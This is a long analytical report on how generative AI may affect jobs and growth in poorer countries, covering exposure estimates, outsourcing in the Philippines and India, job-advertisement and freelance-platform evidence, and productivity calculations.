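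AI is as good at payroll in Borland as in Arland, and clerks in the two countries are equally exposed. Borland is less exposed overall only because more of its people farm. The size of the gap depends on the measure. Arland's share of exposed jobs is 2.5 times Borland's (50% against 20%), but its average exposure score is only 1.8 times as high.

Real estimates involve far more occupations and a good deal of judgement. The International Labour Organization (ILO) and Poland's national research institute built an index from nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's official list of occupations. They scored the tasks using a survey of 1,640 workers, expert opinion and generative AI. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler applied the index to 135 countries in *Disruption without Dividend* (2026). For countries that publish only broad groups of occupations, they borrowed scores from a country with a similar income,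 population and mix of jobs.

The index uses both the average and the spread of each occupation's task scores. In support of this approach, Gmyrek and colleagues cite American research by Hampole and co-authors, which found that demand for workers fell as the average exposure of their tasks rose, but was higher where exposure varied more from task to task.

### What the estimates say about low-income countries

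Generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and augment 16.2%, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). In high-income countries, it could automate 14.2% and augment 18.7%. The share of jobs open to automation is therefore about three times as large in high-income countries, while the share open to augmentation is only slightly larger. This comparison is the main statistical support for the claim that poorer countries have less to fear from AI and nearly as much to gain.

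The 4.5% figure covers all developing countries, from Chad to China. The World Bank's exposure data include 90 of them, of which only 17 are low-income. Gmyrek and colleagues find that fewer than 3% of jobs in low-income countries are open to automation. They put total exposure there at about 15% of jobs, which would leave roughly 12% open to augmentation, though this subtraction is rough because the two figures come from different sets of countries. The automation estimate is based on detailed surveys in just seven low-income countries, which have about a third of all workers in that income group.

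The World Bank's exposure figures draw on the same research, so they do not independently confirm these results.

The 16.2% is a share of jobs, not a gain in productivity. Suppose AI lets people in those jobs do 10% more work in the same time. If all of them used it, and all jobs produced equally valuable work, total output would rise by 0.162 × 10% = 1.6%. If only a quarter of them used it, the gain would be 0.4%.

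Older estimates of exposure are often higher. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published the best-known ones in 2024. *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Demombynes, Langbein and Weber, 2025) describes them, then presents new estimates for 25 countries.

| Estimate | What it counts | Low-income countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
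| IMF, 2024 | Jobs exposed to AI | 26% | 40% in emerging markets, 60% in advanced economies |
| Demombynes and colleagues, 2025 | Workers highly exposed to AI | 12% | 15% in lower-middle-income countries |
| ILO, 2025 | Jobs exposed to generative AI | 11% | 20% in lower-middle-income, 25% in upper-middle-income and 34% in high-income countries |
| Gmyrek and colleagues, 2026 | Jobs exposed to generative AI | 15% | 32% in high-income countries |

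The studies measure exposure differently, so the lower recent figures don't mean that the threat has shrunk since 2024. The IMF and Demombynes and colleagues both built on a 2021 index that predates ChatGPT and covers AI in general, while the ILO's index covers only generative AI. Each study also uses a different cutoff for counting a job as exposed.

Demombynes and colleagues also report average scores for exposure to AI, on a scale from 0 for dancers to 100 for financial managers, with bus drivers at about 50. Workers in low-income countries average 37, compared with 62 in the United States. A score shows only where a job stands between the least and the most exposed occupations, so 37 does not mean that AI could do 37% of the work.

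The indices mostly agree about which occupations are more exposed. The World Bank compared six sets of scores and found correlations of 0.55 to 0.91, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. But two indices can rank every occupation in the same order and still give very different totals if one counts the top tenth as exposed and the other the top third.

All four estimates find less exposure to AI in poorer countries, and this is the part of the optimistic argument they support best. They are much less reliable as counts of jobs, because their figures for the share of exposed jobs in low-income countries range from 11% to 26%.

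### Who holds the exposed jobs

Exposure can be high among educated workers even where the national average is low. Gmyrek and colleagues find that 32.5% of college graduates in low-income countries have exposed jobs, not far below the 37.7% in high-income countries. A graduate in Mali is much more likely than her neighbours to work in an office, and her job description looks much like that of a graduate in France.

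Exposure also rises with household income. In Senegal, 30% of workers in the richest fifth of households have exposed jobs, compared with 6% in the poorest fifth. In the countries studied, the exposed jobs held by workers with below-average incomes are mostly ones AI might assist, such as driving and selling. The jobs most open to automation tend to pay around or above the middle income.

In high-income countries, 17% of women and 11% of men work in jobs that AI could automate, a gap that exists largely because women hold so many clerical posts. In low-income countries, the share is below 3% for both. AI directly threatens the jobs of mainly a small group of office workers there, and poses little direct risk to most of the poorest people. However, these office workers may support relatives or employ other people, who could lose income too, and exposure estimates leave out those losses.

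### The same job title, different tasks

Applying one set of exposure scores to every country assumes that people with the same job title do the same work. Many indices take their task lists from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. Demombynes and colleagues warn that a job in the United States probably involves more sophisticated tasks than the same job in a developing country, so American lists tend to exaggerate exposure there. They reduced the problem by using 572 detailed occupations instead of a few dozen broad ones. This separates finance managers from shop managers, but it doesn't show which tasks a finance manager in Ghana does.

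The ILO's Polish list doesn't rely on American jobs, but it still describes work in Poland. To find out how much tasks differ between countries, Gmyrek and colleagues used skills surveys from 46 of them. The surveys asked people how often they read, solved difficult problems, dealt with others, used a computer or did physical work.

Workers in richer countries used computers more and did more non-routine analytical tasks, such as solving unfamiliar problems. Generative AI is especially suited to assisting with these tasks. In middle-income countries, workers in equally exposed occupations did more manual work. An administrative assistant there might spend much of the day handling paper documents or setting up events.

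If the payroll clerks in Borland spent half their time filing paper and carrying it between offices, their four tasks might score 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. Their average would fall from 0.7 to 0.35, and their scores would vary as widely as the office manager's. The clerks' jobs would then move from automation to augmentation, and the share of Borland's jobs open to automation would fall from 5% to zero.

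When Gmyrek and colleagues recalculated exposure to AI from the tasks people did, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka dropped in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. They report that Lewandowski and co-authors also found in 2025, using a different exposure measure and method, that differences in tasks significantly change countries' exposure.

The direction of this correction is convincing, but its size is uncertain. The surveys in poorer countries date from 2012 to 2016 and cover only towns and cities. Many people left questions unanswered (38% on average for questions about reading), so the researchers estimated workers' tasks from their computer use instead. People in richer countries use computers more at work, so this method was likely to make estimated exposure rise with income. The comparison of tasks by income group also leaves out low-income countries, where the differences may be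 largest.

When workers do fewer analytical tasks, AI could take over fewer jobs but also improve fewer, so the correction lowers both the 4.5% and the 16.2%. The correction may also be temporary, because a clerk who works with paper files has some protection from AI only until her employer buys computers.

### From what AI could do to what people do with it

Many people in exposed jobs cannot use AI at all. In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed, but only 10% of the people in those jobs have internet access, so

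0.12 × 0.10 = 1.2%

of all workers both have an exposed job and could use an online tool. Shop assistants, whom AI might help with stock and sales records, make up a similar share of workers in Guinea-Bissau (5.1%) and Poland (6.7%). Nearly all of them are online in Poland, compared with 4.3% in Guinea-Bissau.

Lack of internet does more to keep AI from helping people do their jobs than to protect jobs from automation, because the jobs most open to automation are mainly in offices with internet access. About 13% of graduates in low-income countries hold jobs open to automation, and 72% of those graduates have internet access. An employer can also replace a clerk with software running in another country, even if the clerk has no internet at home.

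Exposure scores also go out of date as AI improves. The World Bank has modelled how exposure might change by 2035. In its moderate scenario, AI becomes relevant each year to 2.5% of the occupations it had not yet reached, and the exposed share of jobs in low- and middle-income countries rises to 25%. In its advanced scenario, the yearly rate is 10%, AI spreads to routine manual work in factories and on farms, and the exposed share passes 50%. These yearly rates are assumptions, not forecasts, but the scenarios show how much the low estimates for poor countries depend on AI remaining bad at physical work.

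Exposure measures also leave out jobs that do not yet exist. The World Bank reports that the share of online job advertisements mentioning AI skills has risen sharply since 2023. In the first half of 2025, that share was more than five times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income ones. Software developers, systems analysts and web developers made up 40% of the AI jobs advertised in low- and middle-income countries in 2024. A payroll clerk who loses her job is unlikely to get one of these without years of training.

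### What job advertisements show so far

Researchers often look for signs of displacement in online job advertisements, because firms publish them quickly and in large numbers. In *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, Liu, Wang and Yu use American data to compare how demand changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 for occupations that AI could more easily replace and for less vulnerable ones.

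Suppose job advertisements for occupations vulnerable to AI fall from 1,000 to 800 a month, while those for other occupations fall from 1,000 to 900. Hiring has slowed across the economy, so AI cannot account for the full 20% drop. The researchers would subtract the 10% drop in other occupations and attribute the remaining 10 percentage points to AI.

This comparison is fair only if both groups would have followed the same path without ChatGPT. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes evidence from Iscenko and Millet that they might not have. In the United States, many of the most exposed occupations are in information, finance and professional services, where hiring is sensitive to interest rates. Job advertisements in these occupations began falling before ChatGPT's release, around the time the Federal Reserve started raising rates sharply. Some of the 10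 points in the example could therefore be due to higher interest rates.

The widest international evidence comes from a study by Huang and colleagues, described by the World Bank, of online job advertisements in 84 economies from 2021 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for jobs that AI could more easily replace fell clearly in the 42 high-income economies. In the other 42, the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant.

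This fits the exposure estimates, but an insignificant result could also mean that AI has caused a small loss of jobs that the data are too noisy to reveal. The 42 economies include upper-middle-income countries as well as low-income ones, and an average across them can hide losses in particular places. In China, another study found that generative AI had reduced job advertisements, especially for entry-level, well-paid and highly educated workers in larger and richer cities. Advertisements for exposed office jobs have also fallen in South Asia.

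Online job advertisements cover very little of the labour market in a low-income country, where about nine workers in ten are informal. Suppose 100 people there start work in a month. Ninety begin farming, trading or helping in a relative's shop, and ten get formal jobs, four of them through online advertisements. Data from those advertisements would cover 4% of new work. They would omit both a self-employed typist whose customers switch to a chatbot and a shopkeeper who earns more by using one.

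This gap matters less for automation than the 4% suggests, because most informal workers farm or trade, while the jobs most open to automation are in offices, where employers are more likely to advertise online. But online advertisements can still miss office jobs, since a ministry may recruit its clerks by examination and a small firm may hire a relative of the owner. Advertisements also measure only hiring, so they miss employees who lose their jobs or have their pay cut. The World Bank calls its conclusions tentative because the data do not fully represent low- and middle-income countries.

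In the World Bank's 2026 survey of firms in six middle-income countries, few expected AI to reduce their number of employees over the next three years. Managers may be reluctant to predict layoffs, though, and a firm that grows by using AI may take customers from a competitor that shrinks.

The World Bank attributes the smaller effect on job advertisements in poorer countries largely to firms there using less AI. If so, job losses may grow as more firms adopt it. Low use also limits the gains from AI, so a fair comparison cannot assume wide use in clinics and on farms but almost none in offices. In the Bank's survey, firms in information technology and professional services had the highest rates of use.

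## Outsourced work in the Philippines and India

A call centre in Manila can lose work to AI even if no business in the Philippines uses it, because its clients are abroad. An American bank that pays the call centre to answer account holders' questions can have software answer some of them instead, or ask the call centre to use AI itself and charge less. Low use of AI has so far limited job losses in most developing countries, but it does little to protect people in business process outsourcing, who do call-centre, back-office and similar work for firms in other countries. Obstacles to using AI in the Philippines, such as power cuts in the provinces, don't affect a bank's decision in New York.

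The Philippines and India are not low-income countries, but they are the two largest sellers of outsourced work, so if AI destroys jobs through trade, the losses should appear there first.

### Fewer hours per call, but perhaps more calls

AI reduces the labour that goes into each call, but it also makes each call cheaper, so clients may buy more of them.

Suppose a call centre has 100 agents who answer 1,000 calls an hour, and the client pays $1 per call, of which 70 cents covers labour. If AI cuts the labour needed per call by 30%, 70 agents could answer the same 1,000 calls. The cost of a call falls by 30% of 70 cents, or 21 cents. If the call centre passes on the whole saving, the price drops to 79 cents.

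The number of extra calls the client buys depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which economists call its elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, the client spends the same amount as before and gets more calls for it. At 2, it buys so many more calls that its total spending rises. If *s* is the share of labour saved, *c* is labour's share of the cost and *e* is the elasticity, then

jobs after ÷ jobs before = (1 − *s*) × (1 − *cs*)^(−*e*).

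The first part is the labour needed per call, and the second is the number of calls, each relative to its level before AI. The table shows the results for *s* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.7.

| Elasticity (*e*) | Calls per hour | Agents needed | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 70 | −30% |
| 1 | 1,266 | 89 | −11% |
| 1.5 | 1,424 | 100 | About zero |
| 2 | 1,602 | 112 | +12% |

At an elasticity of 1, the client buys 27% more calls, but 11 of the 100 agents still lose their jobs. The break-even point, where no jobs are lost, is an elasticity of about 1.5. It is 1 ÷ *c*, or 1.43, for very small labour savings and rises as AI takes over more of the work. If AI saved 80% of the labour, the elasticity would have to be nearly 2 to keep everyone employed.

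The formula assumes that AI costs nothing and that clients receive the whole saving, which both raise its estimate of jobs. If the software cost 5 cents a call, the price would fall only to 84 cents, and at an elasticity of 2 the call centre would need 99 agents instead of 112. If the software were free but the call centre kept half the saving as profit, it would need 87 agents. The formula also assumes that wages stay the same and that clients do not move the work to another country.

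The savings so far look modest where AI only assists agents. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) cites a study in which AI assistance raised the number of customer problems solved per hour by 15%, which means about 13% less labour per problem. Jobs would then fall by 4% if the elasticity of demand were 1 and rise by 5% if it were 2. According to Davao Today's *AI agents to wipe out call center industry*, managers now give Filipino agents 170 seconds for tasks that used to have a limit of 200, a saving of 15%, though some of it may come from agents working harder. Savings would be much larger if software handled whole calls without an agent. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* argues that AI could bring routine services back from emerging economies, depending on how the technology develops.

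The elasticity is harder to estimate. If calls become cheaper to answer, a bank might start offering help at night or outsource work that its own staff used to do, though its customers will not lose more cards. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, believes that clients are already responding this way. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quotes him as saying that "companies are buying more of it, not less". He calls this Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. But agents can lose their jobs even when clients buy more calls. In the example, clients buy more at any elasticity above zero, but the number of jobs grows only if the elasticity is above 1.5.

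AI translation could also change who competes for the work. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Rogelberg that labour becomes easier to trade across countries when language is less of a barrier. Filipino agents could then serve clients in Japan or Brazil, but agents elsewhere who speak little English could also compete for the American clients on whom the Philippines depends.

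### How many people work in the Philippine industry

Published figures range from 1.3 million to 2 million workers, mainly because they refer to different years.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1.3 million | The whole industry in about 2019 |
| 1.7 million | The whole industry in 2023 |
| 1.82 million | The whole industry in 2024 |
| 1.9 million | The whole industry in 2025 |
| 1.68 million | Contact centres only, in 2025 |
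| 2 million | The 2025 total, rounded up |

Betai and Chen (2026), in *Automation without Borders*, still use the lowest figure, which dates from about 2019. BusinessWorld's *Outsourcing industry tempers goals* reported a forecast that growth of 3–7% a year would bring the workforce to 1.42–1.57 million by 2022, which implies about 1.3 million in 2019. The 2023 estimate comes from *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market*, a study by Cucio and Hennig (2025) for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Manila Bulletin (2026) gives the totals for 2024 and 2025, citing the industry association, IBPAP. Quiambao (2026), in *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*, gives the number in contact centres. Slok describes the 2 million total as call-centre employment, but it also includes programmers, animators and accountants.

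Contact centres provided 89% of the industry's jobs in 2024, according to AMRO, an economic research office for East and South-East Asia. The whole industry employed only 3.8% of the country's workers, but its revenue equalled 8.2% of national output and it brought in about 64% of services export earnings. A large loss of contracts would therefore also hurt landlords, shops and others who depend on these workers' spending.

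The Philippine outsourcing industry has grown since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that employment rose by 8.2% in 2023, which implies about 1.57 million workers at the end of 2022. By 2025 the industry had added roughly 330,000 workers to that total, an increase of 21%. But as The Straits Times points out, firms can cut some positions while adding others, and they might have hired even more people without AI.

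### Warnings from the IMF and the World Bank

Cucio and Hennig found that outsourcing has a higher share of jobs at risk from AI than any other part of the Philippine economy. They scored occupations for exposure to AI and for "complementarity", which measures how far skills, responsibility and social context protect people from replacement. They counted a job as at risk if its exposure was above the median and its complementarity was below the median. They matched these scores to a 2022 labour survey that included about 80,000 workers. About a third of workers were highly exposed, but most of them had high complementarity, leaving 14% of the workforce at risk.

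Like other exposure estimates based on American job descriptions, this one shows which jobs are more vulnerable, not how many people will lose them. Such estimates can be far from actual losses. In 2017, an International Labour Organization study estimated that 89% of Filipino outsourcing workers were at high risk of automation, yet the industry has added hundreds of thousands of jobs since then. But the 2017 forecast was based on older software that could not hold a conversation, so its failure is weak evidence of what today's AI will do.

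Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025) reports that the World Bank also warned in November 2025 of a displacement risk unusually high for a country at the Philippines' income level. The Bank's reasons were that much of the work is routine and Filipinos have taken up AI quickly. In March 2024, the country had nearly four times as many ChatGPT visits per internet user as the world average.

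Two-thirds of the Philippine firms exporting digital services told the Bank that they were using AI, but only a quarter said their mix of jobs had changed. Such a change could mean fewer typists and more data analysts with the same total employment, so that figure does not measure job losses. The Bank also warned that if foreign companies develop or host the software, much of the revenue from outsourcing may leave the country. The Philippines could then keep most of its call-centre jobs but earn less from each contract.

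### Slower growth and its causes

In July 2026, IBPAP (2026) forecast that the industry would employ between 1.85 and 2.14 million people by 2028, which is between 50,000 fewer and 240,000 more than in 2025. IBPAP's 2022 plan had aimed for 2.5 million, according to The Philippine Star's *IT-BPM revenue to double by 2028* (2022). Jack Madrid, then IBPAP's president, said its strategy had shifted from adding workers to developing skills for AI and higher-value work, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026).

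Not all of the gap between the old target and the new forecast can be counted as jobs lost to AI. BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026) attributes the cut to both causes. The old target was also out of reach. The Straits Times calculates that it would have required growth of 9.6% a year from 2025, more than twice the actual rate. IBPAP had also lowered its expectations for 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Malaya later reported that a shortage of skilled workers and rising costs were slowing the industry, and that India was no longer its only rival.

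Growth slowed from 8.2% in 2023 to about 4% in 2025, and IBPAP expects 3.6% in 2026. Ammachchi says revenue has grown faster than the workforce largely because of automation and because clients are paying for results instead of hours worked. The difference has been small so far. Dividing the industry's revenue by its workforce gives about $20,900 per worker in 2023 and $21,100 in 2025.

By contrast, a labour saving of 30%, passed on in full, would raise revenue per worker by 13% at any elasticity:

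0.79 ÷ 0.70 = 1.13.

Either AI has not yet saved much labour across the industry, or clients have demanded larger price cuts than the formula assumes. The figures fit both explanations, and they are rounded, so small changes mean little.

American politics may also slow hiring. About three-quarters of contact-centre clients are in the United States, where members of Congress from both parties support a Keep Call Centers in America bill and the telecoms regulator has proposed measures to bring calls back to the country. The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026) reports that the Philippines and India are preparing to fight the plans. The Straits Times suggests that clients may postpone expansion in the Philippines before any restrictions take effect, which would mean fewer future jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

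### Layoffs and suspensions

Industry totals can hide individual losses, especially in the Philippines. Ammachchi writes that companies there rarely announce layoffs and instead place workers on "floating status", which lets an employer suspend them for up to six months without dismissing them. The best-known layoffs in India appear in *AI threatens millions of BPO jobs in India and Philippines*, the outsourcing marketplace Outsource Accelerator's summary of reporting by the broadcaster CNA. The table combines cases from these two accounts.

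| Employer | What happened | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| A Philippine call centre | More than 70 quality analysts lost their jobs | AI took over their work |
| TTEC, Philippines | At least 1,500 agents reportedly went on floating status | Workers say the American company Verizon ended its contract |
| Wipro, Philippines | About 400 employees went on floating status | Alleged poor performance |
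| TCS, India | The company cut 12,000 jobs | CNA presents the cuts as part of AI disruption |
| Oracle, India | The company cut 12,000 jobs | It was increasing its spending on AI |

Only the first case, that of the call-centre quality analysts, clearly describes AI doing the work of the people who lost their jobs. These analysts listen to recorded calls and grade the agents, and software can now do this for every call. One analyst, Ivan, helped train the system that replaced him. BIEN, a network of Filipino call-centre workers, told Davao Today that hundreds of people had been moved to other work, suspended or dismissed after companies adopted such systems.

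Oracle's case is different because a company can cut jobs to pay for AI without having AI that does those jobs. The workers still lose their income, but their dismissal doesn't show that AI can replace programmers. It is unclear whether AI replaced TTEC's workers. They lost their jobs to AI in the United States if Verizon had software answer its calls, but AI may have played no part if Verizon moved the calls to a cheaper call centre.

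Guanzon (2026) reports in *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* that AI helps outsourcing workers in Davao City reply faster and write better English, but that they fear it may eventually replace them. Faster work makes an agent more useful to her employer but may leave less for her colleagues to do.

### Hiring in India

India has the world's largest outsourcing industry. Outsource Accelerator says it employs 6 million people and accounts for 7% of national output. Betai and Chen put the workforce at more than 4 million, perhaps because their count is older or their definition is narrower.

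According to the summary of CNA's reporting, India's top IT firms together added only 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2026 financial year, after adding thousands the year before. This figure is the number of people who joined minus the number who left, so it cannot establish the near-total collapse in demand for entry-level workers that Outsource Accelerator describes. The figure would also be 17 if the firms had hired 50,000 graduates and lost 49,983 experienced programmers. If TCS's cut of 12,000 fell within these nine months, the other firms together must have grown by about 12,000.

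The Indian industry as a whole still added 120,000 jobs in 2025, or about 2% of its workforce. Since the largest firms barely grew, most of these jobs must have been with other employers, such as smaller companies or multinationals' own offices in India. A programmer who would once have joined TCS may now work directly for an American bank's office in Bengaluru. If so, slow growth at the big outsourcing firms partly reflects a shift of jobs to other employers rather than a change in the total number of jobs.

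CNA did find Indian workers whose employers blamed AI for their dismissal. Ravi, a junior programmer in Bengaluru whom his company had named star performer of the year, said the company told him in a dismissal email that AI had reduced the need for staff. Investors are worried too. Indian IT companies lost $50 billion in stock-market value in February 2026 after Anthropic released a coding tool. But share prices reflect expected profits, which can fall because a company has to charge less, even if it keeps its programmers.

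### Job advertisements across South Asia

Job advertisements give better evidence of AI's effect because researchers can compare more and less exposed occupations. The World Bank reports that generative AI has cut monthly listings in South Asia by about 20% for the white-collar jobs most exposed to it and easiest for it to replace. It also reports an average decline of only 1.6% after ChatGPT's release, using data from 196,202 firms.

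The 20% figure covers only the most vulnerable occupations, while the 1.6% figure is the estimated effect of moving from fairly low exposure (the 25th percentile) to fairly high exposure (the 75th). The large changes are therefore limited to a small group of advertised jobs, with little change in most others.

The effects were larger at the South Asian offices of multinational companies than at local firms without foreign customers. One would expect this if AI affects jobs through trade, because a multinational can easily move an automated task from one country to another. The World Bank notes that local firms may also have been slower to adopt AI, which would produce the same pattern.

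A 20% fall in job advertisements can slow the growth of employment without reducing the number of people employed. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, of whom 150 leave each year, and employers hire 200 people a year through advertisements. The occupation grows by 50 workers a year, or 5%. If employers cut their advertisements and hiring by 20%, they hire 160 people, and the occupation still grows by 10, or 1%. Nobody is laid off, but employers hire 40 fewer people each year.

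Those 40 are likely to be young, because most existing workers keep their jobs. If the industry had been hiring only to replace people who left, the same cut would shrink it, again without layoffs. The Straits Times adds that recruits learn by doing simple tasks, so firms that automate those tasks may later run short of experienced staff.

### Why national unemployment is a poor test

Slok argues that if AI were displacing office workers on a large scale, unemployment would be rising in the Philippines and India. Rogelberg reports that it fell instead, from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026 in the Philippines, and from around 7% to 6% in India.

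The outsourcing industry is too small for this test to work. The 1.7 million outsourcing workers in 2023 made up 3.4% of the Philippine labour force, according to Cucio and Hennig, so the labour force was about 50 million. If 200,000 outsourcing workers lost their jobs and none found another, unemployment would rise by

200,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 0.4 percentage points.

More than one in ten Philippine outsourcing workers would have lost their jobs, yet a modest recovery in construction or tourism could hide this in the unemployment rate. India's labour force is more than ten times as large, so the same number of job losses there would move the rate by less than 0.04 percentage points.

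Slok's starting date also makes the trend look better, because the pandemic had pushed up unemployment in 2021. Cucio and Hennig show that the rate in the Philippines had already fallen to 4.0% by April 2024. It was still about 4% in March 2026, according to the May version of Rogelberg's article. It then reached about 5% in July. Unemployment therefore did not fall over the period in which companies began using AI widely. The rise in 2026 doesn't show that AI displaced anyone, though, since monthly rates change with the seasons and with the rest of the economy.

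Many people who lose an office job never appear in the unemployment figures. A call-centre agent who starts selling food from home counts as employed, even if she earns far less. Cucio and Hennig report that 10–15% of employed Filipinos want longer hours or additional work.

Slok's figures for the outsourcing industry itself are much better evidence. Employment there nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, which is hard to reconcile with mass displacement. But the figures don't show that lower prices caused the growth, because clients may also have been looking for cheaper labour or moving more of their own work abroad.

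### Losses on freelance platforms

Freelancers sell work one job at a time, so a client can switch to AI without waiting for a contract to end. Betai and Chen studied records from January 2022 to December 2024 from a freelance platform where 91% of transactions cross borders. They had a GPT model rate how well generative AI could do the work for each of more than 2,700 skills, repeating each rating 100 times. They then compared how demand changed after ChatGPT's release for skills with higher and lower ratings.

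The study estimates that AI reduced the number of contracts going to developing countries by 34% and their total value by 43% for skills with average exposure to AI. The fall in value is 53% on one of the study's slides, which appears to be a similar estimate that was not converted from a logarithmic scale to a percentage. The study found no such effect for freelancers in developed countries.

The 34% compares a skill of average exposure with a hypothetical skill that AI cannot do at all, so it does not mean that a third of all contracts disappeared. If clients spent the money they saved on translation on less exposed services, total contracts on the platform would fall by less than that. The least exposed skills on the list include MySpace and Google Wave, online services that had faded long before ChatGPT. Demand for those skills is a poor guide to how demand for translators would have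 changed without AI.

The number of active freelancers fell by 35% at average exposure to AI. Those who remained had 37% fewer contracts each, but their average contract was worth 41% more, so their total earnings did not change measurably. The best-paid or busiest 1% increased their share of earnings and jobs by 17 to 20 percentage points. Clients seem to have kept buying complex work while using AI for the small jobs that help beginners build a reputation.

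Other studies also found that demand fell for work AI does well, though most do not separate rich and poor countries:

- An early study of the platform Upwork, which its researchers summarise for Brookings, found only small losses. The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs* gives the decline in contracts for the most exposed occupations as 2%.
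- The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million listings from July 2021 to July 2023. Demand for work prone to automation fell by 21% compared with manual work.
- University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* reports that listings in the most affected fields fell by a quarter in two years, especially for short jobs and inexperienced freelancers. Listings for machine learning and chatbot work rose.
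- On Upwork in 2025, The Financial Express reports, listings fell by 32% for writing and 20% for translation. Listings for legal and sales work also fell, by 6–14%, so some of the decline may reflect weaker demand across the platform.

Research on trade in services beyond these platforms is more encouraging. The World Bank cites Stapleton and O'Kane, who found in 2021 that AI increased offshoring to developing countries by making firms more productive. A firm that grows because of AI may need more accounts processed abroad, even if each one takes less time. But that study came out before ChatGPT, when AI could do much less of the offshore work itself. Bastos and Nayyar studied American trade in services for the Bank's 2026 report and found no measurable effect from AI.

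These results are compatible with the losses on freelance platforms. A client can quickly stop buying product descriptions from a freelancer, but a bank that moves its customer service to software has to connect it to customer accounts, satisfy regulators and often wait for a contract to expire. Freelancers may therefore lose work first and call centres later. Or freelancers' losses may remain larger, because an outsourcing firm can use AI itself and sell the client a cheaper service, while a beginner who writes product descriptions has little else to offer.

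## Whether the gains lead to growth, or close off the routes to it

AI can make people healthier or better taught without making their country's economy grow much faster. When a baby recovers from pneumonia, her family is far better off, but national output hardly changes. A lasting rise in income requires people to keep producing more, by using better methods, getting more equipment or moving into more productive work.

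Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) uses M-Pesa, a Kenyan service that lets people send and store money by phone, to illustrate the difference between helping households and raising growth. M-Pesa reduced poverty and helped households through bad times, but the evidence that mobile money raised productivity across the economy is much weaker. Most people used their accounts for payments and did not build up capital. The blog Under Development cites an estimate that M-Pesa lifted 194,000 households out of poverty, about 2% of households in Kenya. An AI service that did as much would be a great success even if it never changed growth.

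Gains in welfare can eventually lead to growth. A girl who learns to read with an AI tutor may earn more at 25, but only if she can find work that pays more to people who can read.

### From cheaper tasks to a larger economy

Economists often estimate AI's effect on productivity with Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper,

gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of output in affected tasks × cost saving on those tasks.

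Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If writing letters accounts for 2% of an economy's costs and software halves that cost, 1% of the economy's labour and equipment becomes free for other uses. Even a large improvement therefore adds little to total productivity if it affects only a small part of the economy.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first released in 2024, applied the theorem to the United States. He started from an estimate that AI could do or speed up about 20% of the work, and assumed that firms would find this profitable for about 23% of that work within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of output. Early trials suggested that AI saved 27% of labour costs, and labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so the total saving on affected tasks is 14.4%. The gain is then

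0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%.

This is the gain for the whole decade, or less than 0.07% a year. A poorer country with half the affected share would gain 0.023 × 0.144, or 0.33%, over the decade. Halving is a reasonable first guess for developing countries as a group, because their share of exposed jobs is about half that of high-income countries. For low-income countries alone, estimates range from about a third to just under half of the high-income share, so their gain could be as small as 0.22% before allowing for their lower use of AI.

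The cost saving may also be smaller where wages are low. Suppose software that costs $100 a month does half of a clerk's work. An American employer who pays her $3,000 a month saves $1,500 worth of her time, or $1,400 after paying for the software, which is 47% of her wage. An employer who pays $200 a month saves $100 worth of her time and spends it all on the software, so there is no net saving.

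Acemoglu's result depends heavily on his inputs, some of which now look low. The 27% comes from early studies of call-centre agents and people doing writing tasks, and newer models can do long, multi-step tasks. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reran the calculation with results from newer models and a projection of further progress. It assumed that AI would make workers 175% more productive by the middle of the decade and would affect all of the 19.9% of tasks that are exposed to it.

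| Inputs | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate for the United States | 0.66% |
| The same, with half the affected share | 0.33% |
| *Scaling Laws*: 19.9% of tasks × 175% × labour's 57% share of costs | 20% |
| The same, with a labour saving of 64% in place of 175% | 7% |
| The same, with 4.6% of tasks affected | 1.7% |

The last two rows correct a problem in the 20% figure. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive needs 36% of the time for each task, so labour costs fall by 64%, not 175%. Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes, so all the larger figures are rough. Even with very capable AI, the gain falls from 7% to 1.7% if firms use it for only a quarter of the tasks it could do. The share of tasks for which firms would use AI is the most uncertain input for a low-income country.

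*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes a different criticism, that Acemoglu left out the most important effects. It argues that AI could double the growth rate of productivity by speeding up research, an effect that a calculation of savings on existing tasks cannot capture. This matters for poor countries because they can use discoveries made elsewhere. A farmer in Chad could benefit from a drought-resistant seed that scientists in another country bred with AI, even if nobody in Chad had a job exposed to AI.

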